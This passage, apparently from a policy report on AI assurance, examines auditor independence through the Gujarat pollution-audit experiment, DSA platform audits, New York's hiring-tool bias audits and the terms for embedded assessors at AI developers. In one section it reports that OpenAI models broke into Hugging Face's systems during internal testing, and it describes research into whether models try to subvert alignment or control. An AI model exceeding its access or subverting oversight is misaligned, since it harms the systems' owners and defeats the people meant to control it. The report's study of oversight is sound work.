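For example, suppose the imaginary market in which screening tools range evenly in quality from 0 to 100 has only one certifier, which publishes each client's exact score for a fee worth 25 points. As in the earlier calculation of disclosure costs, the bottom half of vendors would stay silent. The certifier would earn 25 points from each of the others, or an average of 12.5 per vendor across the whole market. No other fee would earn it more, because at a fee of c, the share of vendors who pay is 1 − 2c/100, and the average earned per vendor, c(1 − 2c/100), is highest when c is 25.

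Now suppose the certifier stops publishing scores and gives the same badge to any vendor who pays. If every vendor has the badge, buyers value each tool at the average, 50 points. If buyers also assume that a tool without a badge is worthless, each vendor will pay almost 50 points for one. The certifier now earns four times as much, and buyers learn nothing about the quality of the tools.

Lizzeri's general result is that, in a range of situations, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard, which at least keeps out products that do more harm than good. Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

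The model depends on buyers assuming the worst about a product without a badge, and experiments suggest that real buyers are not that sceptical. A real certifier would therefore earn less than the model predicts from a badge that conveys no information. The model is still a useful reminder that a popular certificate may not be informative, since vendors may buy it only because their rivals have it.

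### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether payment corrupts auditors, and whether that can be fixed, comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to its pollution regulator. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, whose team visits in three seasons to measure pollution.

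The rules for this system included many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Members of an audit team needed relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified teams every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), which was often less than the cost of taking the measurements. Some auditors had evidently not taken them all. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

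Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use private audit firms. They randomly assigned about half (233, according to 3ie, which funds such evaluations) to a new system with four changes.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
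- Independent technical agencies repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a "backcheck" but not when one would happen.
- From the start of the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how closely their readings matched the backchecks.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the same agencies also made unannounced checks at a random sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems.

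Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of these were only just below it, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a fall of about 80%. They also reported pollution levels 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once, so the researchers could compare each auditor's reports under the two systems. Auditors who shaded their readings for clients who had hired them were more truthful at plants that couldn't dismiss them, which suggests that the new system didn't work merely by attracting more honest people.

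In a separate survey about six months after the last audit visits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants risked the most if auditors reported honestly.

This is unusually strong evidence because the researchers assigned the system at random, measured the true values independently, and tracked the effects on pollution. Its main weakness is that they introduced the four changes together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. A non-experimental comparison suggests that the accuracy payments in the second year helped. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

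Competition did not keep auditors honest under Gujarat's old system, in which the plants were the customers and wanted to pass. Auditors competed hard, but on price and probably on leniency. In Lizzeri's model, competition can reward the certifier that reveals more, but the model assumes that certifiers can't lie and that buyers draw sensible conclusions.

### What AI assurance could copy

A regulator, or a large group of employers, could run something similar for screening tools.

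| Change in Gujarat | Equivalent for screening tools | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A scheme assigns each vendor an auditor from an approved list | The list must contain enough competent auditors without conflicts of interest |
| Central payment | Vendors pay a levy, and the scheme pays auditors a flat fee | Someone has to set a fee that covers proper work on both simple and complex tools |
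| Backchecks | A second laboratory retests a random 20% of audited tools | Vendors must keep the audited version available |
| Pay for accuracy | Auditors earn a bonus when their figures match the retest | It works only for things that both parties can measure |

Backchecks are probably the easiest to copy, and in one way they would work better for AI. A factory's pollution changes from week to week, so an honest auditor and an honest checker can get different readings. An AI vendor can preserve the exact version of the tool that the auditor tested, along with the test CVs, so that a checker can repeat the same test.

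Backchecks, which repeat an audit's tests, need not cover many audits. If an auditor falsifies five reports in a year and each has a 20% chance of a backcheck, the chance that at least one gets checked is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With ten false reports, it is 89%. Backchecks would not cost very much either. If a retest costs half as much as an audit, checking a fifth of audits adds about 10% to the total bill.

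A single retest can't reveal subtle cheating. If the auditor and the checker each test a different set of 400 CVs, the margin of error on the difference is more than four percentage points, so if the auditor had added two points to a tool's accuracy, the gap could be put down to chance. Over 25 retests of the same auditor's work, the margin on the average difference falls below one point, and a habit of adding two points would show up. The regulator would also have reason to investigate if, across all the reported results, an implausible number of tools passed women at just over four fifths of the rate for men, although vendors might only have adjusted their tools until they just met that threshold.

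The Gujarat system would be much harder to apply to frontier developers. There are only a few qualified assessors, and a developer might reasonably refuse to show its most sensitive secrets to one picked at random. Backchecks would work for a test of dangerous capabilities, which a second team can repeat, but would do little to verify a judgement about whether a company's managers take safety seriously, because there is no independent measurement to compare it with.

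The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator that punished plants. An honest audit of a screening tool will change the vendor's behaviour only if employers are willing to stop buying it or someone can penalise the vendor.

### How X changed its auditor

X, formerly Twitter, has had two auditors under the DSA. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reports that the first, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on a platform's duties to assess and reduce the risks it poses to society. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, was already investigating X's compliance with them.

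FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommendation systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not provide it. X also had a policy of leaving more borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people, and treated this only as a way to reduce risk. FTI thought X should also have considered whether the policy created risks.

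X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. Its published reasons were that the Commission was still investigating, that the scope of the duties was uncertain, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. X hired BDO for the second audit.

*X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, by BDO, covers 75 requirements for the period August 2024 to June 2025. BDO reached a positive conclusion, with or without comments, on 51. For another 14, such as duties that apply only after a particular kind of request, BDO checked only the design of X's procedures because nothing relevant had happened during the period. It gave no conclusion on the remaining ten because the Commission was investigating them. Those ten included the duties on which FTI had reached negative conclusions.

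BDO said it lacked enough documentation on the reasons and criteria behind the Commission's investigation to design adequate tests. Its explanation followed guidance from an industry group it belongs to, and Albert thinks auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The explanation has some logic, but FTI reached conclusions despite an open investigation. Terzis and colleagues had warned in 2024 that auditors might make heavy use of a DSA clause that lets them leave out anything they could not audit if they explain why.

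BDO's overall opinion was also "Negative", although it added the word "Qualified". BDO wrote that the opinion would have been "Positive with comments" if not for the ten missing conclusions. FTI had found faults in X's risk assessments, whereas BDO had not judged them, so a reader who compared only the headline results could wrongly think that both auditors had found X at fault. BDO's report also doesn't show whether X fixed the problems FTI described.

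Albert sees X's change of auditor as an attempt to start over. In its management statement, which BDO printed with its report, X says that it engaged BDO but not why it changed firms. X might have had an ordinary reason, such as price. The DSA does not require platforms to keep the same auditor, and some other EU rules require companies to change auditors periodically. We also can't tell from one case how often critical auditors lose clients.

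But whatever X's motive was, the rules allowed it to reject the criticisms of its auditor, FTI, and then choose a firm whose industry group had already advised against giving conclusions in such cases. Other auditors will have noticed this. FTI's criticisms are at least public, because the DSA requires platforms to publish their audits, whereas a company that buys a voluntary audit can often keep an unfavourable one private.

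### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

No law required Anthropic or OpenAI to admit the assessors who began working inside them in late 2026. The companies negotiated the terms, which differ considerably between the two.

Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes Anthropic's terms for the six-member METR team. The table compares these terms with those in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory that will examine how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour.

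| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly matching those of Anthropic's own risk teams | A handful of models, selected internal tests, safety documents and many transcripts. OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests. |
| The company's control over reports | No veto. Anthropic can require cuts in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model designs. | OpenAI can request cuts of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. |
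| What the assessor may say about the limits | Whether it thinks the cuts were justified, without revealing what they removed | What access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

METR's terms are clearly better for the public. "Non-public information" could cover almost anything an assessor learns inside a company, while a short list of categories gives the company less room to remove embarrassing findings. The ban on publishing results about internal models is also a serious gap because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so during internal testing. The unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will read it, but buyers and regulators may not.

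Transluce is one of four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, along with Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can be sensible if a report describes a security flaw that the company hasn't fixed. But it could also keep unfavorable findings from the public until after a product launch, so it matters whether delays have a time limit.

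The agreements differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert attempts to align or control them, while Transluce has six weeks. Apollo Research considers its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the deal. This right is valuable because readers can discount a clean report if they know what the assessor could not see, and granting it is a small concession for the developer.

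Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the employee-level access OpenAI promised.

Transluce is not accepting a fee from OpenAI, which will cover only computing, equipment and workspace. This removes the conflict of interest that corrupted the audits in Gujarat, but Transluce still needs access to advanced AI for its research, and OpenAI controls that access. OpenAI approves the individual staff members, decides on their requests, and will negotiate a larger assessment that both sides intend for early 2027. Even an unpaid assessor has a reason to soften the criticism in its first report if it hopes to be invited back.

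Personal relationships can also matter. In September 2026, before Anthropic announced its terms, the blogger Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges added that METR had too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had over it.

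The point about authority is the most serious. Anthropic compares the METR team to bank examiners, but a bank can't tell its government supervisor to leave. Social ties are harder to assess. The field is small, and anyone who knows enough to evaluate frontier models has probably worked with people who build them. METR deserves some credit for disclosing its ties, but readers can't easily tell how much to discount a report because of them.

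Assessors have published unfavorable findings about developers. METR's 2026 review of how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents found gaps, and OpenAI later widened the monitoring. This is evidence against the view that such work is only for show, though companies that invite assessors in may be the ones willing to hear criticism.

### Whether staff can talk to assessors

Even an assessor given a desk and a laptop at the developer depends on its employees to explain what the documents mean and which ones to ask for. A dispute at OpenAI has raised questions about how freely employees can give that help.

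In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said that an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

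Outsiders can't settle this from the public statements. A company needs rules on confidential information, and an employee could break them for good reasons while talking to an assessor. But employees who don't know what they are allowed to share will tend to say less, and the assessor may never learn what it missed. Anthropic tells its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. A written rule of this kind, with a short list of exceptions, would protect both the employee and the company better than an unwritten understanding.

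### Remedies and what they cost

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships with developers, and contracts to include standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. Disclosure is easy, and there is little reason to delay it, but it leaves the conflict of interest in place. Readers have to allow for the conflict themselves, and they may not know how. An employer who reads that a tool's vendor chose and paid the auditor can't tell whether to subtract two points or ten from the tool's reported accuracy.

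Paying auditors from a central pool goes further, because they no longer depend on the client for their fee. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the developer. A pool needs a fair levy and an administrator, and the administrator becomes powerful. If the developers run the pool together, they could favour lenient auditors. If a government runs it, auditors may avoid findings that embarrass ministers. The fee also has to be high enough to cover careful, repeated measurement.

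Rotation, in which a company must change auditors every few years, prevents long, comfortable relationships between them. But each new auditor spends its first months learning how the company works, which is expensive when the systems are as complicated as a frontier developer's. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when 29% of readings were false passes. If the client picks the replacement, every auditor still has to please potential clients. A rotation rule would not have stopped X from replacing FTI after one audit, and would have given X an acceptable reason for doing so. A fixed term during which the client can't dismiss the auditor would help more, especially if someone else chose the successor.

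Cooling-off periods require people to wait before they move between a developer and an auditor. Brundage and colleagues want them in both directions, so that auditors don't go easy on a future employer and former employees don't review their own work. OpenAI's protocols for its four assessors also include cooling-off periods. These waits temporarily remove qualified people from a field that has too few, and the people removed may know the most about the systems. A wait of several years could leave some specialists with nowhere to work. Cooling-off periods also don't address conflicts of interest that arise when auditors and developers' employees are friends or housemates.

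Someone could also inspect the auditors. The CDEI wanted accreditation bodies to "check the checkers", but accreditation mostly establishes competence, and Gujarat's auditors had certificates. Brundage and colleagues propose a body more like the one the United States created in 2002, after a run of accounting scandals, to oversee auditors of public companies. That body decides who may perform audits, investigates auditors and fines them. The AI equivalent would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. Terzis and colleagues suggest that regulators also analyse whether particular auditors consistently play down certain risks.

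An inspector has to be able to repeat some of the auditor's work, or it will only check the auditor's paperwork, as Power would expect. Repeating the work requires the same scarce expertise and access to the same secrets, and an inspection system would take years to set up. Even so, inspection with retesting seems the most promising of these remedies for ordinary AI products, because it lets vendors keep choosing their auditors while making it risky for auditors to be lenient.

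Another weakness is that a company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it likes. Illinois has addressed this with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so.

The developer will still hire the auditor, however, and could change firms after a critical report. One inexpensive safeguard would be to make any developer that changes auditors disclose its disagreements with the old one, and to let the outgoing firm publish a reply. Publicly traded American companies already have to do much the same when they replace their financial auditors.

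## Whether common audit rules produce consistent reports

Different auditors will soon report on different AI developers under one Illinois law. Readers will need consistent reports to compare the developers, and two older laws show how hard consistency is to achieve. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has produced two full rounds of public audits since 2024. Although the DSA isn't an AI law, its auditors must examine the AI systems that large platforms use to recommend posts and target advertisements. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools.

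Audit reports can be consistent in format, method or conclusions. A consistent format lets readers find the same items in each report. A consistent method means auditors test the same duty in similar ways, and consistent conclusions mean any two auditors would reach the same verdict from the same facts. An employer comparing two screening tools cares most about the verdicts, because a shared template is little help if one auditor passes tools that another would fail. Consistency between verdicts is also the hardest to check, because each platform normally has one auditor at a time. Researchers rarely see two firms judge the same facts, so they have to look for similar cases instead.

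### What the DSA's audit rules fix and what they leave open

Article 37 of the DSA requires yearly audits of platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor checks whether the platform met its many duties, from publishing contact details to assessing risks to elections, and whether it followed any voluntary codes it has signed. The platform must publish the report three months after the audit ends, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

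The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules, partly to make audits comparable. It provides a report template. For each duty, the auditor must reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance and call it "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Comments are for matters such as better internal controls and should not concern compliance itself.

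The rules are much looser about method. Auditors design their own tests, and the platform must not interfere, but they base the audit criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, recounts that major audit firms objected during the consultation, arguing that leaving the criteria to auditors would make reports harder to compare and might undermine auditors' independence. The firms were right, though they also had a selfish reason to want clear criteria, which protect an auditor when someone disputes its judgement.

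### A shared template, but no agreed count

Zornetta studied the 19 reports from the first round, published in late 2024. The accountancy firm EY did about half of the audits, and Deloitte and KPMG did most of the rest. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm. Most auditors worked under ISAE 3000, but FTI and Holistic AI did not. The reports also did not all cover the same period.

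The template lets a reader find what each auditor concluded about a platform's complaints system by looking up the same article of the law in every report. Getting an overall picture is harder. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) notes that most auditors included a summary table of their conclusions only in the second round. Even then, three reports did not state an overall opinion, so KPMG had to infer one. The auditors of Wikipedia and Stripchat gave conclusions on whole articles rather than on each duty.

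As a result, people who read the same reports disagree about what was in them. KPMG found that 11% of first-round conclusions were negative and that 18 platforms, all but Wikipedia, had at least one. Zornetta's table shows 39 negative conclusions out of 1,195, or about 3%, from only eight platforms. The two may have divided up the duties differently, but that would hardly explain the difference in the number of platforms. Zornetta's own tables also disagree about whether Zalando, an online clothes shop, had any negative conclusions. The totals are therefore uncertain, and the descriptions of individual audits are more useful.

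### How auditors examined AI systems

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how auditors tested AI. It uses the first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to compare how auditors checked a few duties that depend on algorithms.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence about the whole period |
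| Do not use profiling to target advertisements at minors | Reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Relied on the age that users state | Gave no conclusion on the wider duty to protect minors, because the Commission was investigating |
| Do not use sensitive data, such as health, to target advertisements | Checked that advertisers cannot select such categories | Noted that advertisers are contractually responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocks banned keywords |

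Even when one firm, EY, audited both YouTube and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, it used different methods to check the same duty. Some of the methods were also weak. Checking that the settings exist doesn't show whether they change what a user sees. None of the advertising checks would catch an advertiser who targeted people with an illness indirectly, by choosing interests they tend to share.

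Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok got worse conclusions where its auditor admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube got positive ones for claims without supporting statistics. This pattern is worrying because it would reward auditors for saying less. But with only four reports and two firms, it could easily be a coincidence.

One proposal is for auditors to simulate users. An auditor could, for example, set up accounts that behave like teenagers and record which advertisements they receive. A second team could repeat such a test more easily than an interview. But two auditors could still get different results unless the rules also specify choices such as session length.

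Holznagel points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY's report on YouTube expressly gives no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the platform's algorithms, though a reader might also assume that the audit covers the recommendation system in general. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. EY could fairly reply that its job was to check particular legal duties, but one of those duties is to assess the risks that recommendation systems create. Holznagel found that EY had mostly checked YouTube's procedure for assessing those risks.

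### Eight platforms, one verdict

Article 26(2) of the DSA imposes a much simpler duty. Platforms must let users declare that a post is commercial, such as a paid product recommendation, and must show the declaration to everyone else. In *DSA Audits*, Annabell compared how the first-round audits of eight social media platforms assessed this duty. All eight platforms passed, four with comments.

The auditors had done quite different work. Annabell lists 14 procedures, and the only one common to all eight audits was asking managers or other responsible staff how the platform handled the matter. Five auditors' reports mentioned inspecting how visible the label was. EY checked whether Facebook and Instagram had translated the label into other EU languages, but apparently did not check this at the other three platforms it audited. Deloitte's sample for LinkedIn was a single video. EY gave no sample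 sizes, although *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) explains that the rules require auditors to justify their sample sizes.

The auditors also disagreed about what the law required. X has no tool for labelling advertising, so its users type hashtags such as #ad. FTI passed this arrangement but commented that X did not detect undeclared advertising. Annabell thinks this comment misreads the law, which requires platforms to give users a way to declare advertising rather than to catch those who don't.

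Eight matching verdicts from eight different examinations could mean that the duty is so easy to meet that any sensible test would show compliance. Annabell doubts this, because her team's earlier research found the tools on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube too hard to find or see. Nobody had defined how visible a label must be, so an auditor had no clear basis for failing one. Likewise, an employer who sees that eight screening tools all passed an audit should ask whether any tool could have failed it.

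### Similar facts, different conclusions

Very large platforms must also report how accurate their content moderation is in each official EU language. According to Zornetta, YouTube and Snapchat did not provide these figures, and EY found both "partly compliant", which seems to be Zornetta's term for "positive with comments". Booking.com left out five languages, and Deloitte found it not compliant, though Booking.com had also failed to describe its moderators' qualifications. Even so, EY's conclusions seem to conflict with the rule that comments should not concern compliance itself, because omitting figures the law requires is a compliance problem.

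Wikipedia's auditor wrongly found that the site had complied with a duty to use the EU's templates for transparency reports, although the templates had not yet come into force. The other auditors treated the duty as not applicable.

The largest differences concern duties that the Commission was already investigating. In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions at Facebook, and KPMG skipped six at TikTok. Both firms argued that the Commission might have significant evidence they had not seen, but FTI still gave conclusions on such duties at X. Holznagel finds nothing in the DSA that allows auditors to skip a duty for this reason, and duties under investigation are presumably among those on which readers most want an independent view.

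The second round brought a new inconsistency. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of open investigations, while the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. This makes X look worse, although the auditors disagreed only about how to describe a gap.

FTI was willing to criticise, but it wrongly found that X had properly sent records of its moderation decisions to a public EU database. Zornetta points out that X's transparency report listed 19,828 automated actions for breaches of its terms, while the database contained no X decisions marked as automated. Both sources were public, so anyone could have found the mismatch by comparing them.

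Similar checks work on other platforms. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, added up the categories in Instagram's first transparency report under the DSA. Of about 76.3 million removals, only 4.9 million were in named categories, and the remaining 71.4 million (94%) were under "other violations". By the fourth report, that number had fallen to about 148,000. The first report therefore explained little about most removals, though this doesn't prove that any figure was false. The rules could require every auditor to run this kind of check, which needs little judgement and would give the same answer whoever did it.

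### Why better results still produce negative opinions

KPMG reports that audit results improved between the two rounds. Among conclusions on individual duties, the share that were positive rose from 72% to 79%, "positive with comments" fell from 17% to 15%, and negative fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG sells DSA audits and carried out three in the first round, so it has an interest in showing that they work, although it also criticises inconsistent testing.

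In the second round, 19 of 23 platforms (83%) still received a negative overall opinion, compared with 84% the year before. The share stayed high because a single negative conclusion on any duty makes the overall opinion negative. Suppose an auditor reaches conclusions on 50 duties, each with an independent 6% chance of being negative. The chance of at least one negative is 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95%. At 11% per duty it is more than 99%, so almost halving the failures barely changes the overall result. In practice some platforms have many failures and others few, which makes a clean report somewhat more likely than this calculation suggests.

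The rule is simple and stops a platform from hiding a serious breach behind dozens of easy passes. But it gives a platform that missed one deadline the same overall result as one that ignored its main duties, so the individual conclusions are a better guide for readers.

KPMG's percentages also need to be read with care because they leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. A platform's figures can therefore improve even if its compliance does not. For example, X's new auditor reached no conclusion on duties that FTI had marked as negative, so those negatives dropped out of the count. The second round also included four platforms that had not published an audit before. One of them, the adult site Stripchat, received the only fully positive opinion.

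Results for individual duties moved a lot in both directions, which the average does not show. The share of negative conclusions rose from 15% to 43% on whether platforms promptly tell people what they decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision. On recommendation systems, it fell to zero from between 13% and 25%, depending on the duty. Because auditors did not test these systems thoroughly in the first round, it is hard to tell whether the platforms improved or the auditors became easier to satisfy.

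A third round, covering 2025–2026, is due in late 2026. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* predicts that it will cover more, including a code of conduct on disinformation and new rules on researchers' access to data. Auditors may also use the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, which are not binding but are much more specific than the law. For example, asking users to state their age, which EY had relied on at Meta, is not enough under the guidelines.

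### New York's exact formula

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves auditors far less room to choose a method. The law, enforced since July 2023, bars employers and employment agencies from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

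An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so a tool that selects 40% of men and 35% of women has a ratio of 0.875 for women. If the tool produces scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer or agency, rather than the vendor, must publish a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

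Two auditors with the same records should therefore get the same ratios, though they still have some choices, such as whether to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Several employers can also share one audit, so the published ratios may be based on data from other employers' applicants. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require auditors to give a verdict. This avoids inconsistent verdicts, but it leaves readers to decide whether a ratio of 0.7 is acceptable.

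The law's bigger problem was that hardly any employers published audit reports. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The law was still new, and the other 373 employers didn't necessarily break it. It covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An applicant who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has one outside the law, or is ignoring the law.

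Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the four-fifths threshold that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a low ratio could also avoid publishing it by dropping the tool or deciding that a recruiter's involvement put the tool outside the law.

*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025), a review by the New York State Comptroller, found the city's enforcement ineffective. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied largely on complaints and had received only two. Candidates can hardly complain about software they don't know about, and those who tried may not have reached the department, since 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never did.

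The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, a large disagreement given that the law specifies what an employer must publish. Some of the potential cases might turn out to be lawful, and the websites may have changed between the reviews, but this is about as close as either regime comes to having two assessors judge the same facts.

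### Missing criteria or weak incentives

Auditors' reports might differ because they lack criteria for what counts as compliance, or because auditors and the companies they audit have little to lose from a poor audit. Regulators should write the criteria if they are missing, but if incentives are weak, better criteria will mostly improve the reports' presentation rather than the audits themselves.

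The DSA audits provide plenty of evidence that criteria are missing. The law uses words such as "timely" and "frequently" and leaves platforms to define them. Holznagel found that Facebook defines "timely" complaint handling as within 72 hours. It considers users to be "frequently" posting clearly illegal content after seven instances in a year, and then blocks them for 24 hours. EY tested Facebook against definitions like these. Another platform could choose stricter definitions, serve its users better, and receive a worse conclusion because it missed its own target.

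Auditors could have written the missing criteria themselves. FTI, for example, used readability measures to test whether X's terms were in plain language, and reported which measures it used. But under its contract with Meta, EY would not give legal interpretations. An auditor that interprets the law risks a dispute with its client, and embarrassment if the Commission later disagrees, so weak incentives may explain some of the missing criteria.

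Exact criteria aren't enough on their own. Pollution limits in Gujarat were numerical, but auditors chosen and paid by the factories still falsely reported that factories met them. New York has a formula, but its fines are at most $1,500 per violation and the city rarely looked for violations. Under the DSA, which allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, all but two of the 25 platforms and search engines due to publish reports in the second round did so. The comparison is rough, because the Commission can easily keep track of 25 large companies, while New York has a great many employers. Still, it suggests that enforcement has more influence on whether reports are published, while criteria have more influence on whether they can be compared.

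Auditors also reported problems at the companies that hired them. By Zornetta's count, 80 duties applied to Booking.com, and Deloitte reached negative conclusions on 17 of them and no conclusion on another 30. At Zalando, Deloitte used the company's own data to recalculate published figures and found errors. The incentive to please clients may make auditors timid about ambiguous duties without stopping them from reporting clear errors.

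The next DSA reports could help show whether missing criteria or incentives better explain why auditors' methods differ. If missing criteria are the main problem, methods for auditing the protection of minors should become more similar now that detailed guidelines exist, while methods for duties without new guidance should stay as varied as before. If methods still differ widely where the guidelines are specific, incentives become a more likely cause, though the differences could also arise because platforms can decline to use the guidelines.

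A better test would give two firms the same evidence and written criteria, with their fees paid by someone who has no stake in the result. If the firms disagreed with each other, the criteria would still be too vague. If they agreed but were both harsher than the auditor the platform had hired, incentives would be the likelier explanation. New York City could increase inspections without changing the formula. If more employers then published audits, that would suggest weak enforcement had been the problem, but if more employers said the law doesn't cover their tools, that would suggest the problem was the law's definition.

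Outsiders can't run the test with two firms, because the underlying evidence is confidential. Solarova and colleagues had only the public versions of the reports, which omit the confidential annexes, so they could study only what auditors said they had done. EY, for example, may have measured how accurately YouTube identifies minors but left the figures out of the public version. The amount of detail in a report doesn't reliably show how thorough the audit was, so some apparent differences in method may be differences in writing. New York's published summaries have a similar limit, because they give the ratios but not the applicants' records.

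The European Commission is in a better position because it receives the audit reports directly and can ask platforms for more information. It could pick one duty, compare how each audit firm tested it, and publish the differences without revealing any platform's secrets.

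## Whether the same people should gather the evidence and report on it

In a Digital Services Act audit, one firm designs the tests, runs them and writes the conclusion. The work could also be divided among a laboratory that measures how a CV-screening tool treats different applicants, an auditor that judges the laboratory's figures, and the vendor, which tells customers the result. Accountants allow both arrangements. The auditor does the measuring in a direct engagement, while someone else does it in an attestation engagement.

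People who favour splitting the work point out that it takes different skills. The UK government, working with the Alan Turing Institute, found that people who audit governance rely more on skills such as leadership and strategy, while technical assessors need a deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. Assurance firms also reported difficulty finding employees with the full range of skills. A firm that can't find one person who understands both sampling error and audit standards can probably still find a statistician and an auditor.

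Splitting the work also adds a second check. To use invented numbers, suppose a tester makes a serious mistake in 10% of jobs and a separate auditor catches 60% of these mistakes. Then 4% of the final reports contain one. If the tester's own team does the checking, it might catch only 20%, because the assumption that caused the mistake still seems natural to the team. Then 8% of reports would contain one. The advantage of a separate auditor shrinks if the auditor sees only a summary of the test, since many mistakes show up only in the underlying records.

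On the other hand, whoever runs a test learns things that never get into the write-up. The tester may know that half the CVs came from one university, or that the vendor replaced the first batch of data after a disappointing trial run. If the tester also writes the conclusion, this knowledge may affect it. Combining the tasks also makes one organisation responsible for the whole result, whereas if they are split, each party can honestly say that it did its own part correctly. A safety case mixes the two arrangements, with the developer gathering the evidence and arguing from it, and an outsider then reviewing the argument.

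### How a test result becomes a badge

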